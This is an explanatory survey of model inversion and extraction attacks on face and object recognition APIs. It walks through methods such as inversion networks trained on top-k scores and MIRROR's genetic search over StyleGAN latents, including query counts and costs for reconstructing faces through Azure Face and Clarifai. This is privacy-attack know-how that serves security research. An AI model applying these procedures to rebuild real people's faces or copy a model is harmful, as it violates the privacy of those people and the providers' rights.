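# Model inversion and model extraction when a recognition API returns scores for only a few classes

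## What a recognition API returns and what attackers seek

Model inversion and model extraction are attacks on machine-learning models. In model inversion, an attacker uses a model's outputs to reconstruct private images, or a likeness of someone the model has learned to recognise. In model extraction, the attacker uses the outputs to copy the model. Both attacks can be carried out without breaking into a computer, because the attacker sends images to the model and studies the answers, as a paying customer could.

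Companies sell access to image-recognition models through recognition APIs, online services that take an image and return the names of the people or objects recognised in it, usually with a score for each. The score, also called the confidence, indicates how strongly the model matches the image to that name. Each person or object the model can recognise is called a class. A model may have thousands of classes while the service returns scores for only ten or twenty, so an attacker sees only a small part of what the model has computed. How much this hinders the attacker depends on the kind of scores returned and the attacker's goal.

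### From an image to a list of scores

An image classifier is a neural network whose last layer produces one raw number for each of the n classes it knows. The raw numbers can be negative and have no fixed scale. A function called softmax turns them into scores. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each raw number, then divides each result by the sum of all the results:

score of class i = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

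Here zᵢ is the raw number for class i. For example, a classifier that distinguishes five people might produce the raw numbers 2.5, 0, 0.2, 1.4 and 0.6 for a photograph. The exponentials are about 12.18, 1.00, 1.22, 4.06 and 1.82, and their sum is 20.28. Dividing each by that sum and rounding gives (0.6, 0.05, 0.06, 0.2, 0.09).

This is the full score vector, which contains the scores of all n classes for one image. Softmax scores are always positive and sum to one, so a change in the photograph that raises one of the five people's scores must lower someone else's. The small scores also carry information. Two photographs of the first person may both score about 0.6 for that person and differ only in how the rest is divided among the other four. Someone trying to work out which photograph produced the scores would need those differences.

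### Shortened answers

A top-k output gives only the k highest-scoring classes and their scores. With k = 2, the customer in the example learns that the first person scored 0.6 and the fourth 0.2. One can write this as (0.6, 0, 0, 0.2, 0), where the zeros are placeholders for three missing scores that are not actually zero.

The hidden tail is the total probability of the classes that a top-k output leaves out, here 0.05 + 0.06 + 0.09 = 0.2. Someone who sees only the top two scores can calculate this total, because 1 − 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.2. They also know that no missing score exceeds 0.2, because a higher score would have replaced the fourth person's in the top two. They cannot work out how the 0.2 is divided among the three missing people. This gap is small with five classes, but with ten thousand classes and ten returned scores, 9,990 scores are missing, although information theory offers a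 way to measure how much uncertainty they actually leave.

A service can also shorten its answer by setting a minimum score. With a minimum of 0.08, it would return three people in the example, but only one for a photograph on which the model was nearly certain. The length of the list then varies with the image, and any class missing from it scored below 0.08. Some services apply both limits. Microsoft's *Face Recognition Operations*, the reference for its Azure Face service, includes a sample request for at most nine candidates with a score of at least 0.7. The sample answer contains one candidate, with a score of 0.8.

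The shortest output an API can return is label-only, which names the best class without a score. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on image classifiers, sort the feedback available to an attacker into label-only, top-k and full-vector outputs, and note that even a top-1 output gives more information than a label alone. The added score is very useful to an attacker who works by trial and error. If a small change to an image raises the top score from 0.60 to 0.63, the attacker learns that the change helped, even though the label stays the same.

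### Scores that sum to one and scores that do not

Subtracting the returned scores from one gives the total of the hidden scores only if all the scores sum to one, as softmax scores do. Softmax suits a model that must choose one answer from a list, such as which of five people a photograph shows. Object labels, however, can overlap. A photograph of a tulip also shows a flower and a plant, and a model that labels objects can give all three a high score.

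In the providers' own examples, the scores for a single image add up to more than 100%. AWS's *DetectLabels*, the reference for object labelling in Amazon Rekognition, shows a sample response in which flower, plant and tulip each score 99.0562 out of 100. In Google Cloud's *Make a Vision API request*, a picture of a dog receives five labels: dog (0.97), vertebrate (0.86), clumber spaniel (0.85), mammal (0.85) and English cocker spaniel (0.76). These add up to about 4.29. In Clarifai's *Prediction Parameters*, a picture of a railway scores above 0.99 for both "train" and "station".

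A common way to produce independent scores is to pass each raw number through the logistic function, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), with no shared denominator. The raw numbers from the earlier example then become 0.92, 0.50, 0.55, 0.80 and 0.65. A top-2 output would show 0.92 and 0.80. Each of the three missing scores must lie between 0 and 0.80, so together they could add up to anything from 0 to 2.4. They actually add up to about 1.7. Someone who sees only the top-2 output therefore doesn't know the tail's total or how it is divided among the classes.

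If the scores in a short list add up to more than one, they cannot have come from a single softmax. Scores that add up to one or less may not have come from one either. Microsoft's sample response, for example, contains a single score of 0.8, which Microsoft defines as the similarity between the submitted face and an enrolled person. Two enrolled twins could both score highly, so the remaining 0.2 is not a probability to be divided among the other people in the group.

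### Naming a face, comparing two faces, labelling objects

"Recognition" covers three tasks, and they give an attacker different things to work with.

In object labelling, the provider fixes the set of classes in advance. The customer sends a picture and gets back names such as "lighthouse" or "sea", with scores.

In the industry, identification means naming a face by comparing it with a gallery of enrolled people. In Azure Face, the customer creates a group and enrols people in it, with up to 248 face images per person. The service compares a new face with all the faces in the group and returns the closest people in order of similarity. The number of classes n is then the number of people enrolled, and the private images an attacker might want are the ones the customer supplied.

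Verification, or comparing two faces, answers the narrower question of whether two pictures show the same person. Its natural output is a single similarity score, so there is no list to shorten, and each query returns at most one number.

The table shows the documented limits for one operation of each of four commercial services. The dates are those of the documentation.

| Service and task | Results by default | Most results a caller can request | Minimum score | Documentation |
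|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Rekognition, object labels | up to 1,000 | 1,000 | 55% by default; the caller can change it | AWS, August 2026 |
| Azure Face, naming an enrolled person | up to 10 | 100 | an internal default; the caller can override it | Microsoft, July 2025 |
| Google Cloud Vision, object labels | no figure given | no figure given; the caller sets a maximum | no such setting in the feature request | Google Cloud, June 2026 |
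| Clarifai, general image recognition | 20 | 200, or more through the support team | the caller can set one | Clarifai, November 2025; Clarifai, older undated documentation for the minimum score |

Google's limit is the least clear of the four. Google Cloud's *Feature* reference defines a setting for the maximum number of results but gives no default or ceiling. According to a comment in sample code for Google Cloud's older C# client, no limit applies by default. Yet Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019), in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, reported that the service returned at most 20 of its more than 10,000 labels. They also reported that Clarifai's list had ten labels, half the present default. The value of k in a test against a live service may therefore not match today's.

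Callers may also be able to get scores for classes that are missing from the default top 20. As of November 2025, Clarifai let callers name particular classes and receive scores for those classes only.

Google restricts face identification much more tightly than object labelling. In August 2026, Google Cloud's *Detect faces* stated that the service did not support recognising specific individuals. The exception is a gallery of celebrities that Google assembled. Google Cloud's *Celebrity recognition*, also from August 2026, reserves that feature for media and entertainment companies or approved partners, who must apply and may use it only on professionally produced material. Google Cloud's default quota that month was zero celebrity requests a minute, compared with 1,800 for object labels. With Azure Face, by contrast, customers build the gallery themselves.

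### Why the lists are short

Recognition services often return short lists of classes for practical reasons rather than for security. Suya and colleagues explain that returning only a few likely classes saves network traffic, and that Google's system draws on tens of thousands of labels, most of which would be of no use to an ordinary customer. One label in Google's sample format takes up roughly 60 characters, so a response with 20,000 labels would exceed a megabyte per picture.

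Minimum scores have a similar purpose. Someone sorting holiday photographs has no use for a "car park" label with a 2% score on a picture of a beach. Microsoft presents its adjustable threshold as a way for advanced users to get better precision on their own data.

Customers can change these limits, which is the clearest sign that they are not meant as defences. An Amazon customer can lower the minimum score to zero, and a Clarifai customer can raise the number of results tenfold with one setting. Researchers have proposed shortening the list of results as a defence, but that requires a limit callers cannot lift.

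### What the attackers hold, want and pay

All the attacks here assume black-box access, meaning the attacker can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the model's parameters, the millions of internal numbers set during training. Atli and colleagues note that an attacker may still know the model's architecture, or guess it from the service's purpose. Suya and colleagues list rate limits, fees and the wish to avoid suspicion as constraints on the number of queries.

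Most attackers also need auxiliary data, meaning public images of the same general kind as the private ones. For a face recognition service, these could be photographs of people unconnected to the service.

**Input reconstruction** is model inversion that aims to recover the particular image behind a given output, including the pose and lighting. The attacker has the scores that a service returned for a photograph they have never seen, perhaps because an app kept the scores after deleting the picture. One method is to send many auxiliary images to the service, record the scores for each, and train an inversion network, a second neural network that turns scores back into images. This takes one query per auxiliary image, after which the attacker can use the network on any set of leaked scores without further queries. But the attacker cannot query the service for scores missing from the leaked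 list, because that would require the photograph they are trying to recover.

**Class reconstruction** is model inversion aimed at a representative image of one class, such as one person's face. Any picture that shows what the person looks like counts as a success. The attacker starts with less, having only the name or number of the class and usually some auxiliary data. The attacker typically searches for the image using a generator, a network trained on public images that turns a short list of numbers into a realistic picture. The attacker submits a generated face, reads the target's score, adjusts the numbers and tries again. Each step takes at least one query, and each new target requires a new search. Returning only the top k scores hinders the search mostly at the beginning, when the target may not be among the k results and the attacker has no score to improve. Once the target appears,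 the response includes the one score the search needs.

Atli and colleagues describe the aim of **model extraction** as a surrogate model whose accuracy on test images is as close as possible to the original's. The attack needs no private output and no particular target. The attacker sends images to the service and trains the surrogate to give the same answers. The images may be a small sample of the original training data, other pictures from the same domain, unrelated pictures from the internet, or synthetic images. Atli and colleagues used 100,000 unrelated photographs in their main experiments. Google Cloud allowed 1,800 label requests a minute by default in August 2026. At that rate, 100,000 queries would take a little under an hour, so a rate limit of this size is a weak obstacle.

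Extraction would also benefit most from the scores the API withholds, because a copy should reproduce how the model scores every class, not just the top one. The attacker pays for the queries once and can then query the copy for free and inspect its parameters, which also gives them a better starting point for inversion.

Published research does not reflect what services return. Suya and colleagues surveyed 164 black-box attacks of a related kind, which alter an image slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. They consider top-k scores the most likely setting for an attack on a deployed classifier, but found only one attack designed for it.

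## Rebuilding a face from a shortened score list

People sometimes publish a recognition service's scores for a photograph but keep the photograph private. For example, some apps rate a face for beauty or age, and users post the ratings on social media. In *Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment*, Yang, Chang and Liang (2019) asked whether a stranger could rebuild a photograph from its scores, even with only the highest few. Their attack was the first to use an inversion network with partial scores, according to *Privacy Leakage on DNNs*, a survey of model inversion by Fang, Qiu and colleagues (2024). The conference version of Yang, Chang and Liang's paper, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), is titled *Neural Network Inversion in Adversarial Setting via Background Knowledge Alignment*.

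This is input reconstruction from a top-k output. Many images would produce the same k scores, and some of them would not look like a face at all. Yang and colleagues therefore define the goal as the most likely image among them:

x̂ = the image x with the highest p(x), among all x for which topₖ(F(x)) = f

Here f is the leaked list, F(x) is the full score vector for image x, and p(x) is the probability of x among public faces. The function topₖ keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The attack approximates this goal with an inversion network.

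### Running the classifier backwards

Earlier researchers had built inversion networks to study what classifiers learn. They used the classifier's own training images and its full score vectors. An outside attacker has no access to the training images, so Yang and colleagues used public faces instead. If F(a) stands for the classifier's scores for a public face a, training adjusts the inversion network G to make this quantity as small as possible:

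average over all public faces a of ‖G(F(a)) − a‖²

The expression between the bars is the pixel-by-pixel difference between the rebuilt face and the original. Squaring these differences and adding them up gives the squared error for one face.

For a classifier that recognises 530 people, G takes 530 scores as input. Its first layer turns them into a 4 × 4 grid with 1,024 values in each cell. Four more layers each double the grid's width and height, producing a grey image of 64 × 64 pixels. Since G produces 4,096 pixels from only 530 scores, much of the detail has to come from what it has learned about faces in general. Once trained, G rebuilds a face in one pass. Yang and colleagues cite about 5 milliseconds per image for a network of this type, compared with 6 seconds for a method that searches for each image separately.

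When several faces fit the same scores, G minimises its squared error by producing their average, which helps explain the results. Suppose a pixel is dark (0.2) in half of the matching faces and light (0.8) in the other half. A guess of 0.5 gives an average squared error of 0.09, while a guess of 0.2 or 0.8 gives 0.18. G therefore learns to produce a mid-grey that none of the faces has at that pixel. The more faces the scores leave possible, the blurrier and more generic the average becomes.

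Yang and colleagues also found that G worked less well with scores in their original form. Softmax squeezes the classifier's raw numbers into the range from 0 to 1, where most of the 530 scores lie close to zero. They reversed this with a logarithm:

zᵢ = log(score of class i) + c

Softmax divides every exponential by the same sum, so the logarithm of a score equals the raw number minus the logarithm of that sum. In the earlier five-person example, the scores 0.6 and 0.05 have logarithms of −0.51 and −3.00. The sum was 20.28, and its logarithm is 3.01. Adding 3.01 to each score's logarithm gives 2.50 and 0.01, which match the raw numbers 2.5 and 0 apart from rounding.

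An attacker doesn't know the sum, which differs from image to image, so training settles on a single value for c. The gaps between the raw numbers are still correct, because c shifts them all equally. The logarithm also spreads out small scores. The scores 0.001 and 0.0001 differ by 0.0009, but their logarithms differ by 2.3. The attacker can take logarithms only of scores that the service has returned, since zero has no logarithm.

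### Training on lists of the same length

An inversion network trained on full vectors does badly with shortened ones. In training, the scores in each vector were all above zero and added up to one. A top-10 list from a 530-person classifier has 520 zeros in place of the missing scores, a pattern that softmax cannot produce. The network processes these zeros as if the classifier had given those people a probability of zero.

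Yang and colleagues demonstrated the problem by giving an earlier type of inversion network the highest fifth of the scores, with the rest set to zero. The reconstructed face was poor. They think the network had probably overfitted, or adapted too closely to the exact form of its training data.

Their solution was to shorten the training vectors in the same way. For each public face, the attacker keeps the k highest scores, sets the others to zero, and trains G on the result:

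average over all public faces a of ‖G(topₖ(F(a))) − a‖²

A zero now means the same thing in training as in the attack. G learns what faces with similar top-k lists have in common, and it cannot come to depend on scores that will be missing during the attack.

Training a network on shortened score lists requires no extra work if the service gives everyone only the top k scores, because the attacker's own queries already return shortened lists. If the service returns full vectors but the victim has posted only part of one, the attacker can shorten the recorded vectors to match. For a leaked list of a different length, the attacker must train a new network but can reuse the recorded answers if they contain enough scores. Limiting k therefore doesn't prevent the training and can only reduce what the victim's list reveals.

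### The test on 530 people

For the private photographs, Yang and colleagues used FaceScrub, which covers 530 people. They managed to download 48,579 of its 100,000 images, cropped them to the face, and converted them to 64 × 64 pixel greyscale. They trained a classifier on 80% of these, and it correctly identified the person in 85.7% of the rest.

The public faces came from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The researchers removed 296 celebrities who also appear in FaceScrub, which left 195,727 images of 9,881 people. The inversion network's training data therefore contained no pictures of the 530 targets.

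At Google Cloud's default rate, an attacker could send all of those images in under two hours. *Targeted Model Inversion* (Jeong, Chung and colleagues, 2024) cites a limit of 5,000 calls a day at Clarifai, under which sending them would take about 39 days.

Yang and colleagues tried k = 10, 50, 100 and 530 (the full vector). They rebuilt randomly chosen photographs from the classifier's training and test sets. The classifier had not learned from the test photographs, so they are closer to a new picture submitted by a customer.

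The researchers judged the new method's faces highly recognisable at all four values of k. The earlier method, which trained on full vectors, gave recognisable faces when k was very large and meaningless images when it was small. With the new method, a smaller k gave a more generic face of the right person, with fewer details of the particular photograph. The network rebuilt one side-view photograph as a side view from 100 scores, but as a frontal face from 50 or 10.

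The averaging effect may explain this. CelebA contains mostly frontal faces, so if a score list fits heads turned in various directions, their average will probably face forwards. For this photograph, adding the scores ranked 51st to 100th was enough to recover the head's direction, but one example cannot establish the cut-off for other photographs or classifiers.

In *A Sample-Level Evaluation and Generative Framework for Model Inversion Attacks*, Li, Bai and colleagues distinguish a person's general appearance (label-level information) from the private content of a single image (sample-level information). In Yang and colleagues' pictures, cutting the list to ten scores removed some of the sample-level information but left much of the label-level information. Shortening the list may therefore help someone who wants to hide what a particular photograph shows, but it does little to protect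 someone who wants to hide their identity.

Ten scores out of 530 is just under 2% of the vector. For the Google service that Atli and colleagues studied, 20 labels out of more than 10,000 came to less than 0.2%. Another of Yang and colleagues' experiments suggests that returning a smaller share does not necessarily give more protection. They trained separate classifiers on 10, 50, 100 and 530 people and gave the attacker the full vector each time. With few classes, the rebuilt faces were again generic.

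This suggests that the number of scores matters more than their share of the total. Ten scores from a model with 10,000 classes may reveal as much as ten from a model with 530, or more, because the attacker also learns which ten of the 10,000 classes scored highest. The comparison is only a rough guide, since a classifier trained on ten people learns different features from one trained on hundreds.

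The researchers also tested the attack on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, with k = 3, 5 and 10. The reconstructed digits were recognisable at every k. But this was an easier test than the one with faces, because the attacker's auxiliary digits came from the same collection and included all ten classes. In a harder version, the classifier was trained to recognise five of the digits, the inversion network was trained on the other five, and the attacker had full score vectors. The network still produced fairly accurate versions of 5, 6, 7 and 9, which were absent from its training data.

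The public images need to be of the right kind. When Yang and colleagues trained the inversion network on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, it rebuilt faces poorly even from full score vectors.

### One face for each name

Yang and colleagues used k = 1, a single name with its score, for class reconstruction. They aimed to produce a likeness of every person the model can recognize.

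The attacker first has to find out how many people the classifier can name, because the inversion network needs one input for each. The researchers sent CelebA faces to the classifier and counted 530 different names in its answers, which was the correct number. This worked because a softmax classifier assigns every face, even a stranger's, to one of its 530 people. If they used all the CelebA images, each name would have come up about 370 times on average.

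They then turned each answer into a list of 530 numbers, with the returned score in the named person's position and zeros everywhere else, and trained the network on these lists. Finally, they fed in 530 one-hot vectors, each with a 1 in one person's position and zeros elsewhere, to represent a photograph that the classifier is completely certain shows that person. The network produced one face from each vector.

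The attacker does not need a picture of the target. For each person, the network trains on public faces that the classifier misclassified as that person, along with their match scores. The attacker then inputs a one-hot vector, which represents a perfect score for the target, and the network produces what is in effect an average of lookalikes, shifted towards the features that raise the score.

Yang and colleagues describe the reconstructed faces as highly recognisable, with features such as eyes, nose and beard. All the reconstructions look straight ahead, although the FaceScrub photographs vary in angle, expression and lighting. An older attack, which needs access to the model's internals to adjust an image pixel by pixel, produced nothing that looked like a face. An inversion network trained on full vectors also failed.

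Counting the names could be harder on a live service. A service with a minimum score might return no name for most strangers, leaving the attacker with few names and few training examples. Yang and colleagues did not test this, and a minimum score would be a weak defence wherever callers can lower it. The attacker can also undercount the classes if some never appear in the answers, which is more likely with 10,000 object labels than with 530 faces.

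The network in this attack still trains on the top score. *Label-only Model Inversion Attack* (Ye and Zhu, 2022) later reconstructed images from labels alone.

### What the small scores carry

The lost side view fits the earlier point that small scores help to tell apart two photographs of the same person. A turned head or a pair of glasses can make the person look slightly more like some of the other people and slightly less like others, which changes the small scores. Suppose a five-person classifier gives these scores to two photographs of the same person:

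- first photograph: 0.95, 0.03, 0.015, 0.004, 0.001
- second photograph: 0.95, 0.03, 0.015, 0.001, 0.004

The top-3 output is identical for both, so no method could use it to tell them apart. The full vectors differ in two positions, but only by 0.003 each, and a network that works with the raw scores may hardly respond to such a small change. Taking logarithms increases the difference in each of those positions to 1.39.

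Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis and Utilization of Hidden Information in Model Inversion Attacks*, designed an attack around the small differences between score vectors for the same person. They inserted a layer between the classifier and the inversion network that increases these differences by enlarging small scores. Fang and colleagues explain that previous attacks had focused mainly on the target person's score and neglected the others.

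Zhang and colleagues improved pixel accuracy on their face reconstruction task by up to 68% over direct inversion. The notes to their code, *Amplified MIA*, show that the faces came from FaceScrub. Pixel accuracy measures how well the pixels match, not how often someone could identify the person.

The extra layer makes differences already in the scores easier for the network to use, but it adds no information, so it cannot recover a score that the service has withheld. Short lists therefore remove some of the information this attack depends on, and they should hinder it more than an attack meant to produce only a general likeness.

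Jeong and colleagues provide further evidence that full score vectors contain details of individual photographs. Their attack uses the logarithms of the scores to steer an image generator. They used a separate classifier, trained to detect glasses, to check whether the rebuilt faces matched the originals on that feature. The accuracy was 80.7%, compared with 69.8% for a rival black-box attack that aims for a typical image of the person. Both attacks used the same generator, so the higher accuracy probably comes from information in the scores about whether the person was wearing glasses.

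### How good the faces are

Yang and colleagues' evidence about short score lists consists of pictures. They chose the examples at random, which guards against showing only the best ones, but they did not measure how often a person or another model could match a rebuilt face to the right individual. Their figures also place the rebuilt faces near the originals, which makes a likeness easier to see because the viewer already knows who each face is supposed to be.

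They did measure reconstruction error in another experiment, in which a dishonest developer trains a classifier and an inversion network together so that the scores retain more of the image. Joint training reduced the average error on FaceScrub test photographs from 0.1072 to 0.0085, while the classifier's accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.8%. Training the inversion network separately, but adding CelebA faces to its data, reduced the error to 0.0083 without affecting the classifier. Additional public faces thus greatly reduced the error even for an attacker who already had the private ones. The researchers did not break these errors down by k.

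Later tests were less favourable. An, Tao and colleagues (2022) tried the one-hot version of the attack in *MIRROR* and got what they call "blurry average faces". The model under attack gave these faces low scores for the intended people, and the attack failed to reconstruct many people at all. An and colleagues' own attack, which searches with a stronger image generator, did much better.

Jeong and colleagues tested Yang and colleagues' method with full score vectors from another 530-person FaceScrub classifier. The method's transfer accuracy, the share of rebuilt faces that a second model also assigns to the right person, was 4.4%, compared with about 0.2% for random guessing and 34.1% for Jeong and colleagues' own attack. The right person was among the second model's top five for 9.1% of the faces rebuilt with Yang and colleagues' method. *Boosting Model Inversion Attacks with Adversarial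 Examples* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) cites another test, by Kahla and colleagues, in which Yang and colleagues' method scored below 2%.

Zhou and colleagues blame the squared-error objective. The features that identify a person may involve only small differences in pixel values, so a network can reduce its error faster by reproducing the rest of the image accurately. They added a penalty for rebuilt faces that a classifier fails to recognise, and included training images altered to change the classifier's prediction. They report that these changes greatly improved recognition. An and colleagues also blame squared error, as well as the inversion network's limited ability to generate detailed faces.

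The low recognition rates also call for caution. Zhou and colleagues point out that a rebuilt face can be easy for people to recognise but not for a classifier. Jeong and colleagues also set a harder task than the original, with a deeper classifier and colour images of 224 × 224 pixels. Fang and colleagues conclude that early attacks with inversion networks perform well only on shallow models and greyscale images. They mention a later attack that recovered colour images by combining the amplification layer with a method for making the score vectors of public faces resemble those of private faces, but it also targeted shallow networks.

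Shortened lists did not cause the 4.4% result, because the attacker had every score. Jeong and colleagues' attack did almost eight times as well, also using full score vectors, so much of the weakness must come from the older inversion method. A stronger generator might therefore also reconstruct faces better from ten scores than Yang and colleagues' network did. Jeong and colleagues tested their attack with full vectors and with labels alone, but not with lists of intermediate length.

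## Rebuilding faces through Azure Face and Clarifai

An attacker who reconstructs a face by search needs only the target person's score from each API response, so returning fewer scores does little to hinder the attack as long as the target's score is included.

### Raising one score, pixel by pixel

In 2015, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, showed that one score could be enough to rebuild a recognisable face from a small classifier. Their photographs came from AT&T Laboratories Cambridge and showed 40 people, with ten black-and-white pictures of each. They used seven pictures of each person for training. The attack starts from a blank image and tries to make this cost as small as possible:

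cost of image x = 1 − the target's score for x

The attack uses gradient descent. At each step, the attacker calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the loss, then adjusts all the pixels slightly to reduce it. Someone who has the model's parameters can calculate these effects quickly.

The researchers attacked three classifiers. The simplest, softmax regression, computes each person's raw number directly from the pixels and misidentified 7.5% of the test photographs. A network with one hidden layer of 3,000 units misidentified 4.2%, and a network with two hidden layers misidentified 3.3%.

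Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk then compared each rebuilt face with five photographs and either picked the person they thought it showed or answered that none matched. For faces rebuilt from softmax regression, 75% of the answers were correct overall, and workers found the target up to 87% of the time when one of the photographs showed that person. Random guessing among the six possible answers would be correct about 17% of the time. Fredrikson and colleagues also report close to 95% for skilled workers, but they defined skilled workers as those who were at least 75% accurate, so the figure partly reflects the selection. The two larger networks produced fainter or blurrier faces. Workers were less accurate with these, but still at least twice as accurate as random guessing.

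An outsider without the parameters can estimate each pixel's effect by changing it slightly and reading the score again. This takes about two queries per pixel, or some 20,600 queries per step for images of this size. Softmax regression needed only five or six steps, so a face would take roughly 115,000 queries, and the results looked identical to those made with the parameters. The larger networks needed about 3,100 and 4,700 steps, or 64 million and 97 million queries, which the researchers estimated would take 50 to 80 days per face. The method relies on tiny changes in the score, and rounding scores to the nearest 0.05 spoiled the reconstructed image.

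Adjusting pixels directly explains much of the cost and the poor image quality. An image of this size has more than ten thousand pixels, and almost no arrangement of them looks like a face, so a search can raise the score a long way without producing a face.

### Searching among faces instead of pixels

The MIRROR attack, by An and colleagues, adjusts the inputs of an image generator. It uses StyleGAN, which works in two stages. A mapping network turns a list of random numbers into a second list, the intermediate latent vector, which typically has 512 numbers. A synthesis network then turns this vector into a face, with the numbers controlling features from coarse to fine. StyleGAN has already learned from public photographs how eyes, noses and mouths fit together, so the attacker doesn't have to use queries to find that out.

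A generator does not guarantee realistic faces. An and colleagues first tried searching the original list of random numbers. They generated 2,000 faces, took the six that scored highest for one target, and improved each over 20,000 steps. The faces became scrambled where the numbers drifted outside their usual range. Even when the researchers kept the numbers within range, three of the four end results they examined closely were unrecognisable. Faces with similar features lie scattered across many small regions of the space of possible lists, so a search easily gets stuck.

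The intermediate vectors are better organised, with similar faces close together. But their values follow an irregular distribution, which makes it hard to tell when a search has left the region of normal faces. The researchers solved this by stepping back to the point just before the mapping network's last operation. There, each number follows a bell curve with a known mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the search can clip it to the normal range:

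clipped value = the value itself if it lies between μ − σ and μ + σ, otherwise the nearer of these two limits

The last operation leaves positive numbers alone and multiplies negative ones by 0.2, so it is easy to undo and reapply. For example, if the search moves one number in the vector to −0.3, dividing by 0.2 gives −1.5. With a μ of 0 and a σ of 1, clipping changes this to −1, and multiplying by 0.2 again gives −0.2. Clipping keeps the direction of the search's change but limits the number to a range typical of ordinary faces.

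An and colleagues found that the discriminator, a more obvious check on realism, rated some blurry faces from older attacks as more natural than real photographs. The discriminator is a network trained alongside the generator to tell generated images from real ones. The researchers think that late in training it learns to detect fine differences between its own generator's images and photographs, which doesn't make it a reliable measure of realism for faces in general.

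### Breeding faces from their scores

An attacker with the model's parameters can still use gradient descent on the 512 numbers. An and colleagues used a genetic algorithm for attackers without the parameters. This search treats each latent vector as an individual and its score as that individual's fitness.

The attacker generates a large number of random faces, queries the service with each, and keeps those with the highest scores for the target as the first generation. The next generation begins with the best face, unchanged, so the top score can never fall. The algorithm fills the remaining places with children:

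1. **Selection.** It draws two parents at random, with a chance proportional to their scores. If four faces score 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, each draw picks the first face 60% of the time.
2. **Crossover.** The child takes each of its numbers from one parent or the other, and the parent with the higher score contributes more. With parents that score 0.6 and 0.2, each number comes from the first with probability 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75.
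3. **Mutation.** The algorithm shifts some of the child's numbers by small random amounts, which introduces features that neither parent had.
4. **Clipping.** It returns any number that has strayed too far to the normal range.

The attacker then queries the service with the new faces and repeats the process until one scores high enough or the limit on generations is reached. In the laboratory this took between four and nine minutes per person. Each new face requires one query, whereas Fredrikson and colleagues' estimate needed thousands of queries for every step. The procedure never uses another person's score.

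### Eight people on two services

An and colleagues tried the attack on Azure Face and Clarifai. They chose eight people at random from VGGFace2, a collection of photographs of more than 9,000 people. They uploaded pictures of these people to each service and queried it as a customer would. The results for each service cover a handful of people.

| Result | Azure Face | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|
| The service identified the rebuilt face as the target | 8 of 8 (100%) | 8 of 8 (100%) |
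| A second model ranked the target first | 3 of 8 (37.5%) | 3 of 8 (37.5%) |
| A second model ranked the target in its top five | 4 of 8 (50%) | 7 of 8 (87.5%) |

Yang and colleagues' inversion network, tested for comparison, came close to zero on both acceptance and transfer accuracy.

The acceptance results show that the search worked on commercial services, whose models the researchers could not inspect. Acceptance alone could help someone pass as another person. An and colleagues note that Uber used Azure's service to check that a selfie matched the person on file. The rebuilt faces may have passed only narrowly, though. The Azure examples in the paper show the values 0.58, 0.59 and 0.66. If these are the scores of the rebuilt faces, a customer who required at least 0.7, as in Microsoft's sample request, would have rejected all three.

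The evidence that the faces resembled their targets is weaker. Three successes out of eight give a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 76% for the true rate. An and colleagues say in their introduction that the transfer accuracy is more than 50%, which fits the top-five results but not the top-one results.

Clarifai's better top-five result may also be partly due to the second model. The researchers measured how far the rebuilt faces were from the real ones using a classifier of only 24 people for Clarifai and, for Azure, a network that distinguished thousands in their other tests. If the same models produced the transfer figures, random guessing would put the right person in the top five about 21% of the time for Clarifai and almost never for Azure.

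The choice of judge can greatly change a result. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026) scored the same rebuilt faces with two versions of one classifier. The standard version recognised the right person in 43.0% of the faces rebuilt from one attacked model. The other version, whose training included images altered to mislead it, did so in 90.1%. The paper studied attackers who have the model's parameters, but the problem applies to any test that relies on a single judge. The result of three out of eight could therefore be too low as well as too high.

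The Azure test took about 2,000 queries, compared with up to 100,000 for a laboratory search, and the researchers noticed no sign that Azure had flagged the traffic. They do not say whether the 2,000 queries covered one person or all eight. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put the price of a commercial face-recognition query at $0.001 or more in *From Head to Tail*. At $0.001 per query, the whole test would have cost $2 if the 2,000 queries covered all eight people, or $16 if each person took 2,000.

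An and colleagues had enrolled the eight people under their own account, so they could query the gallery. To query another customer's gallery, an outsider would first need that customer's credentials or an app that passes on the scores.

### What viewers recognised

An and colleagues also asked people to judge faces rebuilt from laboratory classifiers, rather than from Azure or Clarifai. In one test, participants saw a rebuilt face and tried to find the same person among five photographs. They chose correctly 95.7% of the time when the other four photographs showed random people, 89.3% when they showed people whom the classifier often ranked close to the target, and 78.8% when they showed CelebA celebrities whom the classifier mistook for the target. Guessing would give 20%. Only nine people took part in each version. The researchers report the results alongside those of the attack that uses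 the model's parameters, so the search that uses only scores might do less well.

In a larger study, An and colleagues asked participants which of two rebuilt faces looked more like a real photograph of the target. The 170 participants who remained after outliers were excluded chose MIRROR's face over one from an older attack 88.4% of the time on average.

A much simpler attack is to send public photographs to the classifier and keep the one that scores highest for the target. When An and colleagues compared MIRROR's faces with photographs chosen this way, participants preferred MIRROR's about 69% of the time. In roughly three comparisons out of ten, they thought a photograph of some other celebrity looked more like the target. A score search therefore works largely by finding a lookalike, and the breeding improves on that moderately.

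A high score can also be misleading. An and colleagues found that some faces scored very well for a target but had the wrong gender, probably because the classifier relied on superficial features. They countered this by switching off random parts of the network during the search, which requires access to the model that an outsider doesn't have with a commercial service. They also rebuilt each face several times and favoured results that shared the same names in the classifier's top five, since the wrong faces tended to have more varied runners-up. An outsider could do this second check on a service that returns five names.

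### Searches that learn from their own queries

A genetic algorithm uses each score only to choose which faces to combine into new ones. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Black-Box Model Inversion Attacks*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2023) trained an agent, a neural network that learns from rewards, to choose the latent vectors. The agent proposes a vector, the generator turns it into a face, and the target's score for that face determines the reward. Over 40,000 rounds, the agent learns which parts of the latent space lead to high rewards.

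The reward includes a term for how far the target leads everyone else:

lead term = log(the target's score − the highest score of anyone else)

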